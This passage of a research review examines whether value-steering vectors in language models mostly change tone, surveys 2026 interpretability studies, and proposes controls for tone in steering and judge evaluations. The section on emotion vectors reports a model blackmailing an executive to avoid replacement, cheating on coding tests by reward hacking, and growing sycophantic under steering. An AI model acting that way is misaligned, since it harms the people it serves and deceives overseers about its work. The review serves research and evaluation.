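Steering along the axis changed sentiment ratings in all eight models. It also made every model more likely to give false reasons to support a false answer, and the larger models were no more resistant. The result may not hold for other kinds of model, because five of the eight belong to one family and all eight had been through instruction training.

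In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B got 51 per cent of the alphabet questions right, which is no better than guessing, yet the axis predicted their answers perfectly. The axis evidently follows what a model is about to say more closely than what is true.

Lu and colleagues conclude that language models have one general system for judgment, but their evidence also fits another explanation. They extracted all three axes just before the model gave a favourable or unfavourable answer. A model could compute its answers about abortion and the order of two letters by separate processes, and still use a common direction to express approval or agreement at the end. Steering along that direction would change both answers.

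The word pairs are some evidence against a pure yes-or-no direction, because choosing between "happy" and "sad" doesn't involve saying "yes". But the pairs also included "true" and "false", and "support" and "oppose", and the published result combines all the valenced pairs. A common response direction that carries some valence seems enough to explain the findings. Either way, someone building a value vector faces much the same risk, because the vector can raise a score by making the model more agreeable.

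### From emotions to preferences

Lu and colleagues started from opinions and found an effect on valence. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports effects in the other direction, from emotions to opinions and conduct. The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because the vectors sometimes responded to content unrelated to emotion. The largest dimension of difference between the vectors accounted for 26 per cent of their variation and followed valence. The vectors' positions on this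 dimension correlated 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The researchers stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

To measure the model's preferences, researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then repeated the comparisons, adding an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities.

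The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point gain and 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point loss. A 212-point gain would move the rating for defrauding elderly people about a quarter of the way towards the rating for formatting tables.

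The activities had not changed, so an evaluator who measured values by asking for preferences could record a change in values when the only intervention was an emotion vector. However, the steering strength was half the typical size of the activations, ten times the strength that changed the model's behavior in the most striking cases below.

Emotion vectors also changed how the model responded to doubtful claims. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences seem meaningful and suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting with a witness. When steered towards "loving", it advised the user to paint with intention "instead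 of fearing your gift". When steered the other way, it still rejected the belief, but more bluntly than without steering.

The loving reply differs from the unsteered one in stance as well as tone, since the model stops disputing the belief. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that models trained to be warm agreed more often with users' mistakes. In both cases, an evaluator who scored the reply for kindness would miss that the user had received worse advice.

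### Conduct that changes without a change of tone

Two further experiments tested the model's behavior. In the first, it played Alex, an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario.

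In the second experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. The model could admit this or cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*. In one task, the code had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The model could cheat by writing code that checked a few numbers for a regular pattern and applied a shortcut formula, which would give wrong totals for other lists without warning. The table shows the results for this task and the blackmail scenario, at a steering strength of 5 per cent of the activations' typical size.

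| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating on the adding task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Across all seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it.

Positivity alone doesn't explain these results. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail. Reducing nervousness, a negative emotion, increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts about it. In one run it wrote, "This is ethically justified". A developer who made a model more confident because confidence sounds better could therefore remove a useful restraint.

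A lower blackmail rate can look like an improvement when it isn't one. Blackmail became more common as the experimenters added a little of the "angry" vector, then less common as they added more. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

The model's tone did not reliably show what had happened inside it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning filled with capitals and outbursts ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."). When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as often on the adding task but showed no clear sign of emotion, so a check that compared only the tone of the transcripts would have missed the second intervention.

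All these effects call for some caution because of how steering vectors are calculated. Stories about desperate people probably contain more rule-breaking than stories about calm ones. If so, the "desperate" vector includes some rule-breaking as well as the emotion, just as an honesty vector can include cheerfulness. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors probably still contain some confounds of this kind. It is therefore safer to say that the vector increased cheating than that desperation did.

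Other researchers have found similar emotion vectors in other models, but they have not repeated the experiments on conduct. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports a main dimension in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, whose correlation with human valence ratings reached 0.76 and 0.83. The second dimension, which should represent *arousal* (how intense an emotion is), depended on which model had written the stories. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but only 0.21 with Apertus's. The valence direction also differed between layers, so two developers using different layers could build noticeably different "happy" vectors for the same model.

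Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement by valence and arousal in three other open models, and used steering to make generated text more positive or negative. Valence is evidently easy to find in a language model, so it is also easy to pick up by accident when trying to steer a value.

### Whether models also have distinct moral directions

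Two studies suggest that models represent morality in more detail than a single axis for everything good. If a model had only that axis, every value vector would be a positivity vector. Both studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used the difference of means to build a vector for each of the five moral foundations in 14 models. They used about 200 one-sentence scenes for each foundation, such as someone mocking a stranger for care. For the main steering tests, they subtracted the average for scenes in which someone merely breaks a social convention.

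The steered models then rated items on a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily with steering strength. The changes were modest. In the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope corresponds to a rise of about 0.28 points at the highest strength.

The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems. Yu and colleagues tried every layer of each model and kept the one where the score rose most steeply, provided the rise was nearly linear. With dozens of layers to choose from, a direction unrelated to morality might also meet this standard. They also reported only the score for the matching foundation. Since a higher rating counts as more concern for that foundation, a vector that made the model agree with everything would also raise the score.

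However, positivity is not an obvious explanation, because the vectors come from scenes of wrongdoing and any valence they carry is probably negative. Based on the evidence from Lu and colleagues, negative valence should make a model agree less.

A second test by Yu and colleagues controls better for a general tendency to agree. They built a vector that runs from authority towards care and measured its effect on a different values questionnaire, subtracting each set's average rating from its answers to remove that tendency. Steering towards care should increase concern for other people's welfare and reduce attachment to tradition and conformity. The change was in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent), compared with about half expected by chance.

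Those 84 cases are not independent, because two of the six measures are averages that include the others. The results also varied widely between models, and answers to a separate question about political views changed as predicted in only 4 of the 14. Still, this is the study's best evidence that a moral vector can do more than make a model agreeable.

Neither test rules out valence, because the scenes were not matched for it. Yu and colleagues checked the scenes' emotional wording with VADER, which scores a text from −1 to 1 using a list of positive and negative words. The average was +0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and +0.01 for breaches of convention. They conclude that the five vectors are unlikely to share one negative direction, which is reasonable. But each vector can still include its own difference in valence. Loyalty scenes scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than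 breaches of convention, and authority scenes scored about 1 standard deviation lower.

The care scenes were also less negative than the authority scenes (−0.07 compared with −0.19). The vector from authority to care may therefore contain some positivity, and a more positive model might favour benevolence over conformity simply because benevolence sounds nicer. VADER can also miss cruelty described in cheerful words, as in a scene where someone laughs at a stranger's misfortune.

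The second study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compares moral directions with non-moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson worked mainly with OLMo-2 1B, a small model without instruction training. He added liberty as a sixth foundation and trained a simple classifier for each foundation to tell moral sentences from neutral ones with similar length, grammar and subject matter. Each classifier depends on one direction in the activations, so he could measure the angles between the six directions.

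The moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26. If the model had only one moral axis, the average would have been close to 1. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six directions in the same way for non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, and their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct from one another but share something that the non-moral ones don't.

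The moral directions might be similar because of morality or because of emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Including sentiment among the non-moral concepts doesn't settle this, because the average measures how similar those concepts are to one another, not how close sentiment is to the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap. No one has yet run the comparison that would fill it, using emotionally charged but non-moral sentences.

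Suppose each moral direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared emotional part of length s and its own moral part, which is at right angles to the emotional part and to every other moral part. The cosine between any two directions is then s². If that cosine is 0.26, s is 0.51, so emotion could account for everything the directions have in common while making up only about a quarter of each one's squared length. The rest would still distinguish care from fairness or loyalty.

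The evidence for moral directions is compatible with the evidence for a general axis of approval, because a vector for care can contain both something specific to care and some valence. Neither study measures how much of each there is, and the proportions probably differ between models and sets of texts.

### Whether a reported gain was only tone

None of these six studies directly shows that a reported improvement from steering a model's values was only a change in tone. Lu and colleagues showed that a direction taken from opinions changes sentiment ratings, but they were not trying to improve the model's values. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that emotion vectors change preferences and conduct, which is the reverse of finding that a value vector changed only the tone.

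Yu and colleagues came closest to testing a value vector, but they calculated each rating from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so there was no written advice whose tone could be compared. To show that a gain was only in tone, researchers would have to find, for example, that a vector raised a model's honesty score but the model still gave sellers the same advice in warmer words. Steering can also change behavior without changing tone, as when the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat on the adding task without making it sound more desperate.

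## Controls for tone in steering studies

An experimenter who wants an honesty vector can take precautions against building a cheerfulness vector by mistake. The first concerns the choice of example texts, and the last concerns what the model stores while it reads. Each precaution blocks one particular way that tone can affect the result, so a vector that passes one check can still fail the next.

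### Balancing the example texts

The easiest precaution is to collect texts in which tone and verdict vary independently. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, did this for two other properties of moral questions, reasoning style and polarity. Questions in one style cited a rule, and questions in the other asked about an act's effects on the people involved. Polarity was whether the source benchmark labeled the act acceptable or unacceptable. The training set had 180 examples of each of the four combinations, so a question's style did not predict its polarity.

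Shi trained two simple classifiers on the activations of each of three models, one to recognise style and the other to recognise polarity. Each classifier gave a direction for its property. The table shows how closely an example's position along each direction correlates with each property.

| Model | Style direction and style | Style direction and polarity | Polarity direction and polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
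| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The polarity direction was about as insensitive to style, with correlations below 0.06. Shi also reports that positions along the two directions were nearly uncorrelated, but this follows largely from the design. If two properties are uncorrelated and each direction tracks one of them closely, positions along the directions can't correlate much either.

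It is less certain that the style direction represents a style of reasoning. On 32 questions with new wording, the style classifier got 19 right, which could easily be chance, while a hand-written keyword detector got 24. The classifier also did no better than chance on one benchmark held out of its training, where questions open with the same words in both styles. It may mostly have learned the phrases that mark each style. Shi balanced the four combinations overall but not within each source, so recognising a question's source would also have helped the classifier.

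Separate steering directions can still have overlapping effects. Adding the style direction changed Qwen's verdicts, although that direction barely tracks polarity. It is unclear which way the verdicts moved, because two of the paper's tables give opposite signs for what looks like the same test.

The same design could cross tone with verdict. This is a proposal, since Shi did not vary tone. The four replies to the car seller already fill the four cells, and an experimenter would need a similar set for several hundred dilemmas. Using every dilemma in all four cells would avoid the problem with sources. Let WT be the average activations for warm replies that tell the seller to disclose the fault, WH the average for warm replies that let him hide it, and CT and CH the averages for the curt versions. Then

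verdict vector = ½[(WT − WH) + (CT − CH)]

tone vector = ½[(WT − CT) + (WH − CH)]

Warm and curt replies appear equally on both sides of the verdict vector, so the average difference in tone cancels. Comparing the vector's two brackets is also useful. If they point in clearly different directions, the model represents warm honest advice differently from curt honest advice, and the brackets' average may suit neither kind of reply.

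The questions also need to be balanced so that honest advice means "yes" as often as "no". Otherwise, the verdict vector could capture the model's general axis of approval.

Balancing controls only for the features that researchers choose to balance. Warm and curt replies may still differ in length, for example, unless the writers match them. Shi's keyword test is a useful check. If a list of words separates new examples as well as the activations do, the vector may represent only those words. Balancing also does not remove any overlap between honesty and pleasantness within the model itself.

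### Projecting out the valence direction

An experimenter can try to subtract that overlap with the projection that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models. If v is the value vector and p is a valence direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·p)p

Suppose v also has length 1, and its cosine with p is 0.8. Then 64 per cent of its squared length (0.8² = 0.64) lies along the valence direction. Removing that component leaves a vector of length 0.6.

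It is best to test v′ at this reduced length first, because that shows what the remaining component contributed to the original effect. Stretching v′ back to length 1 makes that component 1.67 times as strong as it was in v, so a higher honesty score after stretching doesn't show that the component caused the original gain.

The method needs a good valence direction. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple way to find one. They wrote nine short stories, each evoking a different emotion, and had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times. They then averaged a model's activations for each emotion and took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. In Qwen3-4B, position along this axis distinguished positive from negative film reviews with a score of 0.832, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on 5,000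 labelled reviews scored 0.837.

Removing a direction that is informative about sentiment can leave most of the sentiment information in place. Radwan and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on all of Qwen3-4B's activations, and it scored 0.909. After they projected out the valence axis and retrained the classifier, it scored 0.907. Removing random directions caused a smaller drop, so the axis did contain some sentiment information, but the other directions contained nearly all of the same information.

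A value vector could keep a good deal of valence after projecting out a single valence direction, p. Suppose the vector has a cosine of 0.8 with p and 0.4 with another valence direction orthogonal to p. The projection removes 0.64 of the vector's squared length, and the other direction accounts for 0.16 of the remaining 0.36, or 44 per cent.

The retrained classifier is a severe test, however, because it can search thousands of dimensions for leftover sentiment, while a steering vector is a single direction that may contain very little. Radwan and colleagues did not steer with their axis, so their result shows how much valence can remain in the activations but not in any particular vector. The practical check is to steer with v′ and see whether the replies still become warmer.

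Projecting tone out of a steering vector can remove too much, as it can with reward models. If the vector stops working afterwards, it may have lost part of the value as well as the tone.

### Comparing with other vectors

Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model's answers. To check whether this explains a result, experimenters also add a random vector of the same length. Shi tested two random vectors and found that they shifted Qwen's verdicts about two-fifths as much as the style direction did. This is some evidence that the style direction has an effect of its own, but two random vectors are too few to show how much such effects vary.

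A random vector is also a weak control. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.017 in magnitude. A random vector therefore contains almost no cheerfulness or honesty. Outperforming it shows that a value vector represents something the model uses, but this would also be true of a vector for pure cheerfulness.

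Shuffling the examples gives a more realistic control. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split their training texts into two sets at random and subtracted one set's average from the other's. The resulting vector reflects how those texts vary but has no systematic connection to the target. Two random halves have similar averages, so this vector is short, and an experimenter should scale it to the length of the real one.

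Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stricter control. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) compared a valence vector with vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. They also applied each vector in reverse. A real effect of valence should reverse with the vector, but some of the concept vectors shifted a model's choices the same way in both directions, which suggests that the model was avoiding whatever the experimenters had steered.

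The most informative control for a value vector is a vector that changes only tone, such as the tone vector from the balanced set. It is better to set the strengths of the two vectors so that both make the replies equally warm. Giving them equal length doesn't ensure this, because vectors of the same length can change tone by different amounts.

Suppose an honesty vector raises a model's honesty score by 12 points and its warmth rating by 1 point. Suppose also that a tone vector, at a strength that raises warmth by the same 1 point, raises the honesty score by 9 points. If the effects are additive, tone could explain 9 of the 12 points.

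Those 9 points could still include a real change in the advice, since emotion vectors changed both the opinions and the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the experimenter also has to count how many replies tell the seller to disclose the fault. If the tone vector leaves that number unchanged, the 9 points came from tone. If the number rises, the tone vector changed the advice too, and the honesty vector may have worked in the same way.

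### Measuring unintended changes

All these comparisons can miss changes that the experimenter didn't measure. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three open models. They steered the models to refuse fewer harmful requests, to make up less information or to show less social bias, and used 18 datasets to see what else changed. Their measure of side effects is

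√(average of (steered score − original score)²)

taken over all the datasets outside the target area. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. Changes of +3, −4 and 0 points average only −0.3, but this formula gives 2.9. It also treats an improvement as a side effect just as much as a loss, so the separate results matter as well.

Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, whatever the researchers were steering. The social behaviours were sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Normative judgment covered everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions. Side effects in these areas exceeded 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 in the other two models, while side effects on reasoning stayed below 2. Suppressing refusals severely reduced Llama's accuracy on moral dilemmas but hardly affected Qwen-2.5-7B's.

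None of these interventions targeted tone or a moral value, so the figures don't show how much an honesty vector would change. They do show that moral answers can shift when someone steers another behaviour. GPT-4o graded the social behaviours, and tone may have influenced its grades.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects in much more detail. They scored the replies of three open models on 67 behaviours, including empathy, and tried to build a steering vector for each behaviour. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed their target behaviour. A judge model rated the replies to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The results form a matrix in which each cell shows how steering one behaviour affected another.

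Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The median size of these changes was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a small control test. A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix of effects. It ranged from terse answers to replies in which the model took more initiative and gave more examples and explanation. Adjusting the ratings for reply length did not remove the pattern. Anyone steering a value should therefore check whether the replies become more elaborate, as well as whether they become warmer.

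The cosine between two steering vectors predicts side effects poorly, though many experimenters use it for this purpose. Raw cosine explained at most 19 per cent of the variation for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent. This is partly because the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

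Projection only guarantees that a steering vector has a cosine of zero with one valence direction at one layer. Later layers can still turn the remaining vector into a change of tone, which weakens the case for relying on projection. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a vector would change over the next four or five layers. For new steering vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine.

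Cosine is still somewhat useful as a warning. For the tenth of side effects that cosine predicted would be largest, the predicted direction was right 66 to 75 per cent of the time. The more elaborate forecast was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A high cosine between an honesty vector and a tone vector is therefore a reason for concern, though there is little reassurance in a low one.

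Yang and colleagues' SteerScope compares 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Its 15 measures include fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, but not tone or moral judgment, so an experimenter studying values would have to add measures of both.

SteerScope's main result is that no method of steering activations expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without causing more side effects on average. This is a reason to include a prompted model in any steering study. Side effects also generally grew with steering strength, so a study that reports only one strength can make a vector look cleaner or more effective than it usually is.

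### Holding the words fixed

Even a complete list of side effects doesn't show how steering produced them. Steering changes the words a model generates, and those words become part of the input for what it generates next. If the model's tone becomes warmer and its later advice changes, the advice may have changed because of the warm sentences it had already generated or because of something steering changed internally.

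Berg and Kaiser separated these explanations using the *KV cache*, the stored results of a model's computations on earlier text, which the model uses to write each new word. The same text can produce different caches depending on whether an experimenter was steering the model while it processed the text.

Berg and Kaiser built a valence vector from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. The model then wrote, without steering, six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. They had it process this text again, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

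They measured the choice as

margin = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

and subtracted the margin for the same text processed without steering. In one published example, positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. The odds of choosing the steered zone went from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, although the model chose the same zone both times.

The results varied across the seven open models. To check the results, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would avoid and combined the two answers. They tested memory by asking the models to repeat a passage word for word.

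| Model | Effect on where to continue | Effect with both questions combined | Memory under stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Yes | Steady |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Yes | Yes | Worse |
| Qwen3-32B | Not reliably | Yes, entirely from the "avoid" question | Steady |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not reliably | Yes, but weaker at the highest strengths | Worse |

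In all seven models, the valence vector had a larger effect on the combined measure than any of 24 random vectors. In the five models with a clear effect on the original question, it also had a larger effect than the vectors for unrelated concepts. The visible words were identical in every condition, so they can't explain the difference.

The text a model writes under steering can also affect its preferences. In another version of the experiment, Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it wrote its passages, and positive steering made the descriptions more pleasant. When the model processed those passages again without steering, it still tended to prefer the zone with the more pleasant description. Steering in the opposite direction during this second pass could reverse that preference. A study that compares only ordinary steered and unsteered conversations therefore mixes the direct effect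 of steering with the effect of the text written under it.

The effect of valence on a model's choices seems to come largely from preference training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages in the training of OLMo-2-32B. The model's internal valence direction was almost the same at every stage, but valence had little influence on its choices before fine-tuning. The influence grew most during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference data. The result comes from one model, but it suggests that preference data can teach a model to act on valence as well as to sound pleasant.

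The experiment doesn't show that hidden valence changes moral verdicts, because nothing was at stake in choosing between the zones. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending the method to choices that matter more. In the car seller case, an experimenter could write neutral descriptions of telling the buyer and of keeping quiet. The model would read both, with positive steering only during the second, and then be asked which course is right. If its verdict shifted towards concealment, the visible tone of the descriptions could not be the cause.

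Even then, it would be hard to say exactly what the steering had changed. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone else visited the zones, and steering during that person's visits affected the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits. They conclude that the model mainly treats the induced state as a good or bad quality of the place. In the seller's case, positive steering might similarly make concealment seem like a better option, which is already close to a moral judgment. So although the method can rule out visible tone, it can't fully separate hidden valence from approval.

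## Tests that vary tone and moral content separately

Most evaluators can see a model's answers but not its internals. They can still separate tone from moral content by editing each answer in two ways. The first edit changes the tone but keeps the verdict and the reasons, while the second changes the verdict, or a reason that decides it, but keeps the tone. If a judge model is grading moral content, its grade should change after the second edit but not after the first.

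### Two kinds of edit

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a reply to the car seller is honest advice. The original reply is "Tell the buyer. They're relying on you for the facts."

| What the edit changes | Edited reply | Should the judge's verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Do tell the buyer. I know it's hard, but they're relying on you for the facts." | No |
| Moral verdict | "Don't tell the buyer. They're responsible for checking the facts." | Yes |
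| Reason | "Tell the buyer. They could sue you over the facts." | Only if the judge is grading reasons |

An evaluator can also edit the case and keep the reply the same, word for word, so that the reply's tone can't explain a change in the verdict. For example, if the buyer's mechanic has already found the fault and the buyer has accepted it in writing, "Don't mention it" is no longer dishonest advice. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) could supply contexts for such edits. Its dataset has more than 1.2 million entries, which describe contexts that make 116,000 actions more or less acceptable and explain why. A language model generated much of the dataset, so people would need to check any context before using it.

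Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, express the two expectations as two rates. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on an answer x, and T(x) is the edited answer, then

S = P(J(T(x)) = J(x)), over edits that should not change the verdict

R = P(J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)), over edits that should change it

S is the judge's *invariance* and R is its *sensitivity*. If a judge keeps its verdict after 180 of 200 tone edits and changes it after 70 of 200 moral edits, S is 0.90 and R is 0.35.

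An edit's group depends on the question the judge is asked, not on the size of the edit, since a single "don't" can reverse the advice.

A judge that calls every answer honest has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both. All three average 0.5, so averaging S and R would hide how differently they fail. Comparing R with 1 − S, the share of verdicts that change when they shouldn't, is more informative. If the two are equal, the judge responds to moral edits no more often than to irrelevant ones.

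The formula for R counts any change of verdict, so a judge that called the original reply dishonest and the permissive one honest would count as sensitive. A moral version of the test should also record whether the verdict changed in the right direction.

Most tests of judge models measure only invariance. The apology test measured it for safety, and Saim and Jiang mainly measured it for moral cases by adding emotions to unchanged acts. A judge that hardly responded to anything could do well on both tests.

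### Stable judges that miss real changes

Chen and colleagues measured both rates for seven judge models, most of them small or cheap, which had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for example by turning "some" into "all". Others made it firmer, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only formatting, clause order or formality.

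A language model wrote the edits, and three human annotators judged their effects. The annotators read all 478 pairs of sentences in random order, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. They agreed in 85 per cent of pairwise comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators agreed that it had the intended effect.

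On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5 per cent of the edits that should have made no difference (S = 0.945) and after only 32 per cent of the edits that should have changed it (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

S is high partly because of the method. Each judge gave a grade, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off can raise one rate while lowering the other, so they compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. The main finding is that R was low at those cut-offs.

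| Edit | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| "Some" becomes "all", or similar | 44.5 |
| Claim extends to a neighbouring field | 44.5 |
| Conditions of the observation removed | 37.9 |
| One observation becomes a general rule | 35.8 |
| Claim covers a wider population | 29.9 |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5 |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0 |
| *Control:* clauses reordered | 8.4 |
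| *Control:* more formal wording | 5.3 |
| *Control:* formatting changed | 2.9 |

These results concern overclaiming in science, and none of the controls changed emotional tone. The experiment has not yet been run on moral advice. Judges might well do better there, because the difference between "tell the buyer" and "don't tell the buyer" is more obvious than whether a sentence includes "may". Finer moral differences, such as which reason an answer relies on, seem more like the edits the judges missed.

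Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues found a similar weakness when a model judged health advice (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). For each of 493 grading criteria, a language model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7 per cent of pairs. In a separate test, the researchers kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8 or 32.2 per cent of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model. Some answers may also have failed to meet or violate the criterion as intended, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

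Ordinary validation can miss a judge's low sensitivity to content because benchmark labels are partly predictable from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to guess the preferred answer in each pair from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. On four public benchmarks, the programs were right 55 to 67 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. They did best on MT-Bench, whose labels come from human votes. Strings of letters also carry some content, so style does not explain all of the programs' accuracy. Still, a judge can agree with such labels fairly often without responding to what the answers recommend.

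Trying to balance the labels can reverse the problem. Another benchmark, RewardBench, restricted the length of preferred answers so that a judge couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7 per cent of pairs. The programs came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles. Combining each content with each style is also useful for measuring moral changes.

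### Related tests on moral questions

Several studies have applied part of this design to models' own moral judgments, though not to their grading of other models' answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked four models who was at fault. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

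The 7.5 per cent is probably mostly noise, because the models also disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they saw the same dilemma again. If a judge's verdicts vary by 8 per cent on identical input, an S of 0.92 doesn't show that tone affects them. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 judges, recommends reporting stability alongside the judge's agreement with itself on identical input. Rewording the judge's instructions lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the other three. This baseline is especially important for evaluators who ask for marks out of ten.

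In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material, including short stories with a positive, negative or neutral mood, to 1,000 moral cases. Eight models then listed the morally relevant features of each case. The number of features often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. This is encouraging evidence of invariance, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because a model that listed "harm, fairness and trust" for every case would look equally stable.

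In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks, such as monitoring a chemical leak, and wrote each scenario in five ways at five levels of harm. A model could make the same choice at every level of harm or switch once as the harm grew, but it should not go back and forth. At a single level of harm, rewording the scenario changed how often a model took the measured action by up to 99 percentage points.

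A model that always acted would pass both tests, just as a constant judge, which rates every answer the same, gets a perfect S. The researchers therefore added versions in which everyone involved clearly favoured acting, and others in which everyone clearly opposed it. A model that ignores the facts fails one of these two sets. An evaluator can catch a constant judge the same way, by including some plainly good answers and some plainly bad ones.

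A training experiment shows that stable answers can be misleading. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. The model began to write more directly and to use "must" and "should" more often. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent before training. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent, compared with 45.3), and it chose the correct moral of a fable less often (53.4 per cent, down from 56.5). An evaluator who looked only at its confident tone and consistent answers would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved.

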